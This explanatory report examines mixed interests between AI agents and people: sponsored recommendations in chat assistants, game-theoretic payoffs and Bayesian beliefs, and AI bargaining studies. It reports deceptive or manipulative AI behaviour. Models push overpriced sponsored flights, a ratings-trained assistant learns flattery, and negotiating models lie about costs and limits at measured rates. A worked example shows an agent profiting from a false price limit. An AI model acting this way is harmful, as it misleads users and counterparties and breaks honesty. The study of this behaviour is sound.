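# Mixed-interest interaction between AI agents and humans, including persuasion

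## AI agents, the people they deal with, and whose interests they serve

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, roughly as *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines the term. Many agents now deal with people by recommending products, answering questions, haggling over prices and writing email. The agent and the person often have mixed interests, meaning some outcomes are better for both of them while others are better for one at the other's expense. Salesmen, brokers and paid advisers have always had mixed interests with their customers, and much of the theory of AI agents with mixed interests comes from economists who were thinking about people.

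Suppose a reader asks an online bookshop's chat assistant for a historical novel that isn't too long. The assistant asks a question or two, shows her some titles and recommends one. The shop makes a profit on every book, but some publishers pay it extra for each copy it sells of certain "sponsored" titles. The reader and the shop both want her to buy a book she enjoys, since the shop makes a sale and she may come back. Their interests conflict when an ordinary title would suit her best but the shop would gain more by selling her a sponsored one that suits her only passably.

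Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built roughly this shop as an experiment. They had 2,012 frequent eBook readers browse a real catalogue of Kindle titles and choose one to receive, most of them with the help of a chat assistant. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored and didn't tell most participants. Participants chose sponsored titles far more often when an assistant was instructed to push them than when they used a search page. Because the selection was random, the sponsored titles were on average as good as the rest of the catalogue. The potential loss to a reader in such a shop is that the recommended book suits her taste less well, to the extent that the recommendation follows sponsorship.

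### The parties, and why their interests diverge

The agent is the AI system that chooses the messages or actions, here the shopping assistant. The user is the person who talks to it and decides what to do, here the reader. The operator is the firm or person that deploys the agent and sets its instructions, here the shop. The publishers who pay for sponsorship matter through what they add to the shop's earnings. A counterparty is the person on the other side of a negotiation or game from the agent. The bookshop example has no counterparty, but if the reader sent her own agent to bargain with a second-hand dealer over a first edition, the dealer would be the counterparty, and the agent writing to him would be working for the reader.

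Interests diverge most plainly in that last case, where the agent acts for one person and affects another. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected such cases to be common, and argued that research on AI cooperation should therefore go beyond settings where everyone wants the same thing. When the reader's agent tries to pay the dealer as little as possible, it is working as intended.

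An operator's commercial aims can also conflict with the interests of the user an agent is talking to. Language models are expensive to train and run, and their use has grown faster than the revenue from it, which, as Salvi and colleagues note, makes advertising an attractive way to make up the difference. The operator usually conveys its aims to the agent through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that the user normally never sees. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, reran an earlier experiment in which the system prompt makes the model a booking assistant for a flight site with three sponsoring airlines. A user asks for help getting to Mumbai, and the model can offer two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Many models recommended the sponsored flight, even though a user who takes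 it overpays by at least $500.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish three sources of commercial influence: payments by advertisers, a platform's favouring of its own products, and steering by outsiders, who word a product description or web page to sway the agent without the operator's cooperation. In the last case, the agent may work against both the user and the operator. They also stress that commercial influence need not hurt anyone. A busy reader may welcome an assistant's mention of a relevant book, and a conversation can help her put a vague wish into words better than a search box can. Users would leave if assistants offered them no such benefits.

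Finally, training can give an agent a goal that neither the user nor the operator chose. For example, a developer who wants an assistant that gives good advice may train it on customers' ratings and end up with one that pursues high ratings, which it can also get by flattering customers.

### Agents in use in 2026

Advertising came to chatbots on a large scale this year. OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February to adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers of ChatGPT, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer, and states that they do not influence what ChatGPT answers. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT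 Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers that month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers in October, across 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

Other companies have made different choices. Comparing official policies as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei found that Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers, Google shows them around its AI-written search summaries and in some markets within them, and Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads and unsolicited product placement. They found no company that publicly described selling places inside the text of an answer. The documented practice is therefore milder than that of the bookshop, where the recommendation itself is for sale. Outsiders can't easily check whether practice matches the documents, because they would need the operator's instructions and logs,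 as Salvi and colleagues point out.

Personal agents, which act for their owners in dealings with others, also reached ordinary subscribers in 2026. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the owner connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the owner closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Meta's rival Muse does similar work, and *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both can access their owners' email, logins and calendars. The approval step protects the owner but does little for the people the agent emails.

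### What it means for an AI to have interests

In this report, an agent has an interest in an outcome if we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has the goal of reaching that outcome. This lets us study what a shopping assistant does without settling whether it feels anything. It also fits the approach of Zhang and colleagues, who want researchers to study AI agents somewhat as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in a given setting and changing the setting to test a hypothesis.

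We could run such a test in the bookshop by moving the sponsorship at random from one set of titles to another and changing nothing else. If the recommendations follow the sponsorship, "sell sponsored titles" predicts the assistant's behaviour better than "find this reader the best book". Qiu and Mei use the same comparison to define commercial influence as the probability that the system recommends a product with a commercial intervention minus the probability without it, for the same user in the same context. If a sponsorship deal raises the chance that the assistant recommends a certain novel to our reader from 10% to 40%, the influence is 30 percentage points.

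Interests in this sense belong to a deployed agent, with its instructions, memory and tools. The same model can promote sponsored novels under the shop's system prompt and look for the cheapest copy under the reader's. A goal that predicts an agent's behavior well in one setting may predict it badly in another, so attributing a goal to an agent is a hypothesis about its behavior across a range of situations, and it can turn out wrong.

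### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. To use invented numbers, suppose the best-suited title is worth 6 to the reader after she has paid for it, and the sponsored title is worth 3. She can also leave and find a book elsewhere, which is worth 4 after subtracting the trouble. The shop earns 1 if she buys the best-suited title, 3 if she buys the sponsored one, and nothing if she leaves. The agent pursues the goal its operator gave it, so its payoff is the same as the shop's.

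| | Reader buys what the agent recommends | Reader leaves and looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends the best-suited title | reader 6, shop 1 | reader 4, shop 0 |
| Agent recommends the sponsored title | reader 3, shop 3 | reader 4, shop 0 |

A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation a party may face. "Always recommend the sponsored title" is a strategy for the agent, and "buy whatever it recommends" is one for the reader, who cannot tell whether a recommended title is the sponsored one. A best response is the strategy that earns a party the most against a given strategy of the other party. If the reader buys whatever the agent recommends, the agent's best response is to recommend the sponsored title, which earns it 3 instead of 1. If the agent always recommends the sponsored title, the reader's best response is to leave, which earns the reader 4 instead of 3.

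A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Recommend the sponsored title" and "leave" form an equilibrium. If the reader stayed instead, their payoff would fall from 4 to 3. If the agent recommended something else, it would still earn 0, because the reader would have left anyway. The other three combinations in the table are not equilibria, because in each of them one side could do better by switching.

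In equilibrium, the reader gets 4 and the shop 0, but honest recommendations and a trusting reader would have given them 6 and 1. Good intentions are not enough to get them there, because once she trusts the agent, it gains by switching to the sponsored title. The shop lacks commitment, a way to bind itself to honest recommendations that the reader can know about and rely on. Dafoe and colleagues name trust, deception and commitment as problems that appear once interests are mixed. In their traffic example, a driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car can credibly promise to keep moving and not settle in front.

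The table covers a single visit, and a shop that hopes the reader will return has more to lose by misleading her. Equilibrium is also more a benchmark than a forecast, because people often miss their best responses, and Zhang and colleagues review tests in which language models' strategic choices changed with the context of the problem.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

So far the reader has known the agent's strategy exactly. More often she can only assign probabilities to what it might be, and she revises them as the conversation proceeds. Her prior is the probability she assigns to a possibility before a message arrives, and her posterior is the probability she assigns to it afterwards. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the prior to the posterior.

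Suppose one title in five is sponsored, as in the experiment, so her prior for any given title is 0.20. Suppose she also knows that the assistant recommends 80% of the sponsored titles that come up and 20% of the ordinary ones. If it recommends a novel, how likely is the novel to be sponsored?

Picture a hundred titles. Twenty are sponsored, and the assistant recommends 16 of them. Eighty are ordinary, and it recommends 16 of those too. Of the 32 titles it recommends, half are sponsored. In symbols:

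P(sponsored | recommended) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

The numerator is the chance that a title is both sponsored and recommended, and the denominator is the chance that it is recommended, whether or not it is sponsored. The message raises the probability she gives to the title being sponsored from 0.20 to 0.50.

Whether she should still buy depends on the payoffs. If a recommended title is worth 3 to her when it is sponsored and 6 when it is ordinary, then at even odds she can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5, which beats the 4 she would get elsewhere. She does better to leave only when the probability of sponsorship exceeds two thirds. The agent could therefore recommend every sponsored title and only 20% of the ordinary ones without losing her, because her posterior probability of sponsorship would be 0.56. If it recommended only 10% of the ordinary ones,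 the posterior would rise to 0.71 and she would leave.

A reader also learns something when the assistant does not recommend a title. Only 4 of the 68 titles it passes over are sponsored, so the posterior probability that such a title is sponsored is about 0.06. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each case occurs, equals the prior: 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.06 = 0.20, up to rounding. This holds for every recommending habit, so an agent can raise a well-informed reader's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others.

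All of that assumes the reader knows that the shop takes money for recommendations. If she doesn't, her estimate stays at 0.20, and she expects a book worth 5.4 to her but gets one worth 4.5 on average.

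## Cooperative, competitive and mixed interests

Whether two parties' interests agree depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose the bookshop example has simpler numbers, and even the sponsored book is better for the reader than nothing. A well-matched book gives her 4 and the agent 2, a sponsored book gives her 2 and the agent 4, and no purchase gives both 0. The reader and the agent agree on two of the three pairs of outcomes, since both prefer either sale to no sale, but they disagree about which book she should buy.

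Two parties have pure common interest if, for every pair of outcomes, the one that is better for one party is also better for the other. They are in pure conflict if the one that is better for one party is always worse for the other. All other cases are mixed, including the bookshop example. Dafoe and colleagues draw the same three-way division. Ties complicate it slightly, because a party may be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference matters a great deal to the other, and can then do the other a favour without making itself worse off.

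### From Schelling to the 144 games

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that pure conflict is a special case. Even in war, it would arise only if the aim were extermination, because enemies usually both prefer a limited war to one that ruins them. Similarly, a union does not want to bankrupt the employer, and it may do best if the threat of a strike is enough. Schelling therefore took "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than the opponent, and he saw most conflicts as essentially bargaining situations. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he listed price wars, blackmail, child discipline and manoeuvring in a traffic jam among the book's subjects.

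The idea that one situation can have both conflict and common interest built into it was less obvious than it now looks. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister. Strachey knew that enemies could have some interests in common, but until he read the book he had assumed that these were separable from the conflict. In the bookshop example, the two are hard to separate because the same recommendation makes the sale and determines who gains more from it.

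Anatol Rapoport and colleagues later catalogued the smallest situations of this kind, in which two players each choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways if there are no ties, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 combinations of rankings, many of which differ only in the order in which the actions are listed. According to Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues in *Classification by decomposition* (2021), Rapoport's group reduced the 576 to 78 distinct games in 1978 and used the degree of conflict as one way to sort them. David Robinson and David Goforth counted 144 in 2003 because they treated games as distinct even when they differed only in which player held which position.

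Dafoe and colleagues use the 144 games to show how rare pure conflict is. The exact figures follow from the definitions above, because for any ranking the first player has, only one of the second player's 24 possible rankings matches it and only one reverses it. So 6 of the 144 games are pure common interest, 6 are pure conflict, and the other 132 are mixed.

This count gives every combination of rankings equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often people are actually in pure conflict. It does show that the conditions for the two pure cases are strict, and both cases become rarer as the number of outcomes grows. With four outcomes, one combination in 12 is either pure conflict or pure common interest, and with five it is one in 60.

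Much AI research has focused on pure conflict. Many of the field's best-known successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a program gets no practice at cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues made a rough keyword-based count and found that 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

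### How much conflict? Splitting the payoffs

Rankings show where interests conflict but not by how much. For that, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split each pair of payoffs into a part that the two parties share and a part on which they are exactly opposed. If u is the user's payoff and a is the agent's:

shared part = (u + a) / 2

agent's opposed part = (a − u) / 2

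The agent's payoff is the shared part plus its opposed part, and the user's payoff is the shared part minus it. In the bookshop this gives:

| Outcome | Payoffs (user, agent) | Shared part | Agent's opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-matched book | 4, 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sponsored book | 2, 4 | 3 | +1 |
| No purchase | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shared part is 3 for either book, so both parties have an interest in a sale, but their interests conflict over which book is sold.

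There is a simple link between the split and the rankings. For a move from one outcome to another,

(change in u) × (change in a) = (change in shared part)² − (change in opposed part)²

Both parties gain or both lose when the shared part changes by more than the opposed part, and one gains while the other loses when the opposed part changes by more. Going from no purchase to the sponsored book changes the shared part by 3 and the opposed part by 1, so both parties are better off. Going from the well-matched book to the sponsored one changes the shared part by 0 and the opposed part by 2, so the agent gains what the reader loses. Suppose the sponsored book is so bad that the reader would regret buying it, with payoffs of −1 for her and 4 for the agent. Its shared part is then 1.5 and its opposed part 2.5, so the parties also conflict over whether she should buy it at all.

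In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two parties could reasonably agree on. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the $3 vendor went to the beach and the other went to the airport.

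The shared part of that arrangement is $340 each. Kalai and Kalai then adjust for bargaining strength by treating the opposed part as a separate game, in which each vendor tries only to do better than the other. Both choose the beach in that game too, where the opposed part is $100 in favour of the $3 vendor. The proposed result is therefore $440 for the $3 vendor and $240 for the other. To reach it, the $3 vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the other $160 to go to the airport. Both earn more than they would have by competing. The solution requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players.

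It also requires comparable units. Vendors can count in dollars, but a reader's enjoyment and a shop's profit have no obvious common scale. If we count the agent's payoffs in half-dollars, they double to 4, 8 and 0. The shared parts become 4, 5 and 0, and the sponsored book now appears best for the two parties together, although nothing in the shop has changed. Changing the units alters the amounts but not which comparisons the parties agree or conflict on. We could put the reader's side in dollars by asking what she would pay for each book, but then a rich reader's tastes would weigh more than a poor reader's.

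Common interest can be measured by comparing how two parties rank the possible outcomes. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) did this for games in which a sender signals to a receiver, who then acts. Games with more common interest were more likely to have at least one equilibrium in which the signals carried information. Economic models of advice often use a different measure, the bias b, which is the distance between the action the sender wants and the one that is best for the receiver.

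A further objection to the half-sum, half-difference split is that it measures what is at stake better than it predicts behaviour. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) favours a different decomposition, which separates payoffs that affect a player's choices from those that don't. Suppose a publisher paid our shop a fee every time a reader opened the chat. The fee would change the opposed part of the payoffs, but the shop would have no new reason to recommend one book over another.

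### Cases that test the definitions

Identical goals do not guarantee identical judgements. An assistant with no sponsors may know the catalogue better than the reader does, while she knows her own taste better. If they disagree about a novel only because they believe different things about it, they would agree once each learned what the other knows, and their interests are still purely common. But the reader may not be able to tell this disagreement from a conflict of interest, since in both cases she sees only a recommendation that puzzles her. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course, points out that unequal information can make dealings between almost fully aligned agents resemble mixed cases. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that even agents with shared goals can send signals that some theories classify as deceptive.

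Three parties cannot all be in pure conflict with one another. If the reader and the publisher each rank the outcomes in reverse of the shop, then the reader and the publisher rank them alike. Dafoe and colleagues note more generally that adding a third party usually gives some pair an opportunity to cooperate, even if only against the remaining party. In the bookshop that pair is the shop and the publisher, who both gain when the reader buys a sponsored title that suits her less well. Comparing interests pair by pair is therefore safer. Kalai and Kalai's solution was limited to two players for a related reason, because it relies on a method for solving games of pure conflict that is defined only for two. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) offers a more general solution that matches theirs for two players.

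How far their interests conflict also depends on which outcomes are available. If the reader has already paid and must take one of the two books, she and the agent are in pure conflict. If she can also leave with neither, their interests are mixed, because both want to avoid that outcome.

Side payments can also align opposed interests. In Kalai and Kalai's Sacrifice game, the first player can decline, which leaves both players with nothing, or sacrifice, which costs the first player $1 and earns the second $3. The players rank these two outcomes in opposite order. But if the second player can promise $2 in return for the sacrifice, each ends up with $1, and both prefer the deal to nothing.

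A payment can make one outcome better than another for both parties only if that outcome has a larger total payoff. The payoffs for our two books both total 6, so no discount could make both the shop and the reader prefer the sponsored one. If a higher fee from the publisher raised the shop's payoff on the sponsored book from 4 to 6, the shop could give the reader a discount worth 3. The reader would then get 5 and the shop 3, and both would prefer this to the well-matched book.

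The definitions are hardest to apply when an agent can change what a person wants. Suppose the reader starts with the payoffs in the table, but after a long, charming conversation with the agent she values the sponsored book at 4 and the other at 2. Under her new payoffs, she and the agent have pure common interest. The agent removed the conflict by changing her preferences, while its own goal stayed the same. The definitions take payoffs as given, so they can't settle whether to use the old ones or the new ones. Dafoe and colleagues also take the parties' fundamental preferences as given.

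Using the payoffs she had before the conversation is a sensible default, since otherwise an agent could count any successful sales talk as agreement. But it isn't always right, because she may have discovered that she had liked sea stories all along. In that case, the conversation corrected her estimate of what the book was worth to her without changing her tastes. It could be very hard to tell from a transcript whether her tastes changed or only her estimate did.

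### Whose agent is it?

An aligned AI system is not necessarily good for the person talking to it, because that person may not be its principal, meaning the person or firm on whose behalf it acts.

Dafoe and colleagues describe getting an agent to serve its principal as a vertical problem, in which the principal's wishes have priority and the agent's preferences must be made to match them. If this succeeds completely, the two rank every outcome the same way and so have, by definition, pure common interest, while partial success leaves them with mixed interests. For example, an assistant that has learnt to seek high ratings shares its developer's preference for good answers but also favours flattery, which the developer does not want.

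Horizontal problems arise between principals whose preferences all count, such as the reader and the shop. No one's preferences automatically take priority, so the parties have to find terms that each can accept. Dafoe and colleagues observe that research on alignment and human-machine interaction gives relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which are the main difficulties in horizontal problems.

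The bookshop's assistant has a vertical relation to the shop and, when it talks to the reader, represents the shop's side of a horizontal problem. Aligning the assistant more closely with the shop does not reduce the conflict between shop and reader, and may leave the reader worse off, because the assistant then pursues the shop's side more faithfully. If the reader sends her own perfectly aligned agent to deal with the assistant, the two agents will have the same mixed interests as their principals.

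The Cooperative AI Foundation considers whether developers could avoid this by making agents generous to everyone they meet, but notes that companies have clear financial incentives to build agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit. A shop could still choose to put its readers first, but its agent would then be following the shop's changed goals.

### If nearly everything is mixed

Under these definitions, calling a situation mixed seems to tell us almost nothing, because 132 of the 144 games are mixed and, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, so are virtually all dealings between people. The label covers two friends who would each prefer a different café, as well as a blackmailer and a victim who agree only that they don't want the police involved.

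On its own, the label "mixed interests" is mainly useful for ruling out two simple policies. A person whose interests fully match those of a better-informed AI agent can follow its advice. In a strictly zero-sum situation, she has no reason to act on anything it tells her that she can't check. When interests are mixed, neither policy is safe, and what she should do depends on where their interests conflict and by how much.

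Böörs and colleagues sorted symmetric two-by-two games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs, by whether the shared and opposed parts of the players' interests pull in the same direction and which is stronger. This gave 24 regions, and games that theorists already regarded as importantly different fell into different regions, which suggests that these distinctions matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opposed part is stronger and leads both players away from the outcome they would jointly prefer. Computer experiments with repeated play gave the scheme some preliminary support. A shop and its customer are not in a symmetric game, so the 24 regions don't directly apply to them, but the same two comparisons can be made.

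The degree of common interest also affects how much the parties can tell each other. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) modelled how communication evolves between a sender and a receiver whose interests match to varying degrees. The level of common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between them, though in rare cases substantial information got through with almost no common interest.

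### People facing agents with partly opposed goals

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied whether people do better when they can see the reasoning of an AI agent whose interests only partly match their own. They compared two versions of the same five scenarios. In one, the language model GPT-4o played both the agent and the human in 2,000 simulated conversations. In the other, 290 participants in the United States took the human role.

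Two of the scenarios were job negotiations in which an AI hiring manager and a candidate settled a salary and a starting date. The manager earned points for a low salary and a late start, and the candidate for the opposite. In the "high-stakes" version, the two sides' points from any deal added up to 8,400, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The "low-stakes" version made the date worth only a third as much to the candidate, which created room for a trade:

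| Deal | Manager, both versions | Candidate, high stakes | Candidate, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1 June, $110,000 | 3,000 | 5,400 | 3,800 |
| Start 1 August, $115,000 | 3,900 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

In the high-stakes version, moving from the June deal to the August one helps the manager and hurts the candidate. In the low-stakes version it helps both, even though they still have opposite preferences about salary and the date. Common interest can therefore come from combining issues on which the parties disagree, as long as they weigh those issues differently. Even the high-stakes version may not be pure conflict. If both sides earned nothing without a deal, almost every deal would leave both better off.

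In the remaining scenarios, the agent had a motive to hide something. A sales agent could gain by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable, an assistant arranging professional contacts had misaligned interests to conceal, and a health organisation's representative had reason to play down travel restrictions to prevent panic. Cohen and colleagues also varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability, ability to infer the other side's thoughts, and transparency. A transparent agent occasionally showed the human its internal reasoning.

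In the simulated negotiations, the candidate's assigned personality had the largest effects, and agreeable candidates scored fewer points. With real participants, the agent's traits mattered more, above all its transparency. Transparency was associated with lower negotiation scores in the high-stakes version and higher scores in the low-stakes version, as we would expect if openness mainly helps people find trades. But in both versions it lowered participants' ratings of the agent's truthfulness and of how well they had achieved their own goals.

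The evidence for any single effect is limited. Each scenario had only 58 participants, divided among several versions of the agent, and the statistical method estimates the relative strength of effects without testing whether each is significant. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the weak effect of that trait among real people is little evidence of how much the trait matters. Still, the mismatch between simulated and real participants is a reason to be cautious about studies that use language models in place of users.

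A language model that graded the transcripts rated the transparent version of the sales agent as more truthful, but participants rated it as less truthful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning damages trust by drawing attention to the agent's competing goals, and they conclude that designers should adjust transparency to the setting instead of maximising it. But the sales agent did have a motive to withhold what the buyer needed to know, so a buyer who trusted it less after reading its reasoning may have been judging it more accurately.

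## Bargaining and repeated dilemmas between people and AI agents

The reader in the bookshop could only accept a recommendation or leave. If she sends her own agent to haggle with a second-hand dealer over a first edition, both sides can make offers, refuse them or walk away.

### Sharing a gain and enlarging it

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept. Suppose a dealer will accept $60 or more, because another customer has offered $60, and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any price between these limits leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. The trade creates a gain of $40, and how the two share it depends on the price. At $80, each gains $20.

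In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a general rule for such cases. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would get without a deal. For a price p the product is

(p − 60) × (100 − p)

which is largest at p = 80, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400. Nash showed that, given some technical assumptions, only this rule meets four conditions: it never passes over an outcome that is better for both, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it ignores the units in which we count each party's payoff, and it gives the same answer if we delete options that it would not have chosen anyway. The condition about units avoids the difficulty with Kalai and Kalai's split. Doubling the numbers on the dealer's side doubles every product and leaves the best price where it was.

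The rule assumes that both parties know each other's limits, and it predicts little about how a real haggle will go. But it shows why alternatives matter so much. If another shop offered the reader the same edition for $90, her limit would fall to $90 and the even split to $75.

They can also discuss things other than price. Suppose the dealer could have the spine repaired for $10, and the reader would pay $30 more for a repaired copy. Including the repair raises the total gain from $40 to $60, and at a price of $100 each side gains $30. Negotiation researchers call this creating value. Claiming value means getting a larger share of whatever gain there is, which is all that haggling over a single price allows. The two sides in the low-stakes job negotiation of Cohen and colleagues could create value because they weighed salary and starting date differently.

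### A lie about the limit

Suppose the agent tells the dealer that its owner cannot go above $75, and the dealer believes it. The zone now appears to run from $60 to $75, and an even split gives a price of $67.50. The reader gains $32.50 and the dealer gains $7.50, instead of $20 each. The lie has moved $12.50 from the dealer to the reader, and the total gain is still $40.

But the agent doesn't know the dealer's limit either. If the dealer would accept as little as $80, an honest agent would have bought the book for $90, and each side would have gained $10. After the lie, the dealer sees no price that could suit both, so they don't make a deal and lose the combined $20 gain.

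If the two floors are equally likely, honesty earns the reader $15 on average and the lie earns her $16.25, so a purely selfish agent would lie. The lie stops paying once the chance of the low floor drops below four in nine. At equal odds, the reader's extra $1.25 costs the dealer $11.25, reducing the dealer's average gain from $15 to $3.75.

The agent could try to back down after a refusal, but a dealer who expects agents to back down has no reason to believe their claims. An agent can easily make the claim even when it's false, and the dealer can't check it, so a sensible dealer would discount it and might well respond by overstating the lowest price they would accept. Would a better bargaining procedure give both sides a reason to be honest?

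### Why private limits cost deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do so without losing some worthwhile deals. In their model a buyer and a seller each know what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. Both parties are risk-neutral. The theorem is that no bargaining procedure can then meet all of these requirements in equilibrium:

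- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then;
- neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a broker who asks both parties for their true values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to this broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to examine procedures in which both parties report honestly.

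Getting both parties to report their limits honestly takes more money than the trade generates. The buyer has no reason to understate her value if her report cannot affect the price she pays, for example because she pays the seller's limit. She then receives the whole gain from the trade. Similarly, the seller has no reason to overstate his limit if he receives the buyer's. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, the buyer would pay $60, the seller would receive $100, and someone else would have to provide the missing $40. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* states that the gains from trade are half of what it would take to make both parties honest. Charging the parties for taking part can recover some of the shortfall in some cases, but never all of it.

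Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much is lost in a simple case, where both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible rules, the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One procedure that achieves this is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, each side names two thirds of its own value plus a fixed amount, which is $8.33 for the buyer and $25 for the seller.

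A buyer whose true limit is $100 therefore names $75, the same figure the reader's agent claimed. A dealer with a floor of $60 asks $65, and they trade at $70. A dealer with a floor of $80 never sells, since no buyer names more than $75. Under these rules about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total value.

The theorem does not apply to every sale. If everyone knew that the dealer's floor was either $60 or $80 and that the reader would pay $100, a fixed price of $85 would always produce a deal, because the ranges do not overlap. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the assumption that money simply adds to each party's utility and finds that fully efficient trade is then often possible. But where the theorem applies, more skilful AI agents won't remove the loss, because it comes from private information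 and the freedom to walk away. Letting an agent prove its instructions to the other side wouldn't solve the problem either, because its owner could write a false limit, such as $75, in those instructions.

### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at an elite American business school negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Each side had private instructions and a private fallback if they failed to agree, and the two exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the "pie", their combined gain over those fallbacks.

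| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | price only | several |
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Student's share of the pie | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's share of the pie | 60.3% | 46.2% |

In the property sale, GPT-5 took significantly more than half, whether or not the researchers gave it extra software to track the negotiation and plan its next move. In the job negotiation, the students came out slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More than nine in ten sessions of each kind ended in a deal.

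These results don't establish that GPT-5 haggles well but handles several issues less well. The students had special coaching in multi-issue negotiation just before the job exercise. In the property exercise they always played the seller, so any advantage built into the buyer's role would look like skill on GPT-5's part, and no pairs of students played that exercise for comparison. Zhu and colleagues do have student pairs for another job negotiation, in which 23 pairs achieved on average 87% of the largest possible joint value, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. The model can therefore clearly create value as well as claim it. Because GPT-5 dates from 2025, these results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

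The same researchers had 13 models bargain against each other and used a language model to judge how often each one lied. The rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Several models lied far more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can discuss only price has few arguments besides claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the other side can't check. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference in lying. This is what we would expect from the $75 claim when it doesn't prevent a deal.

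### What changes when the user is there

In most tests of negotiating agents, the agent receives a written description of what its user wants and then works alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared this with a setup in which the agent could consult its user before and during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations between agents, covering seven games and eight models, with another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the user.

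The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Its agent made more demanding opening offers, conceded in smaller steps and held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Earnings rose most in a game about setting a single price (36%) and one about dividing a single sum (26%). They did not rise in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where doing well depends partly on finding trades that suit both sides. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the counterparty's share.

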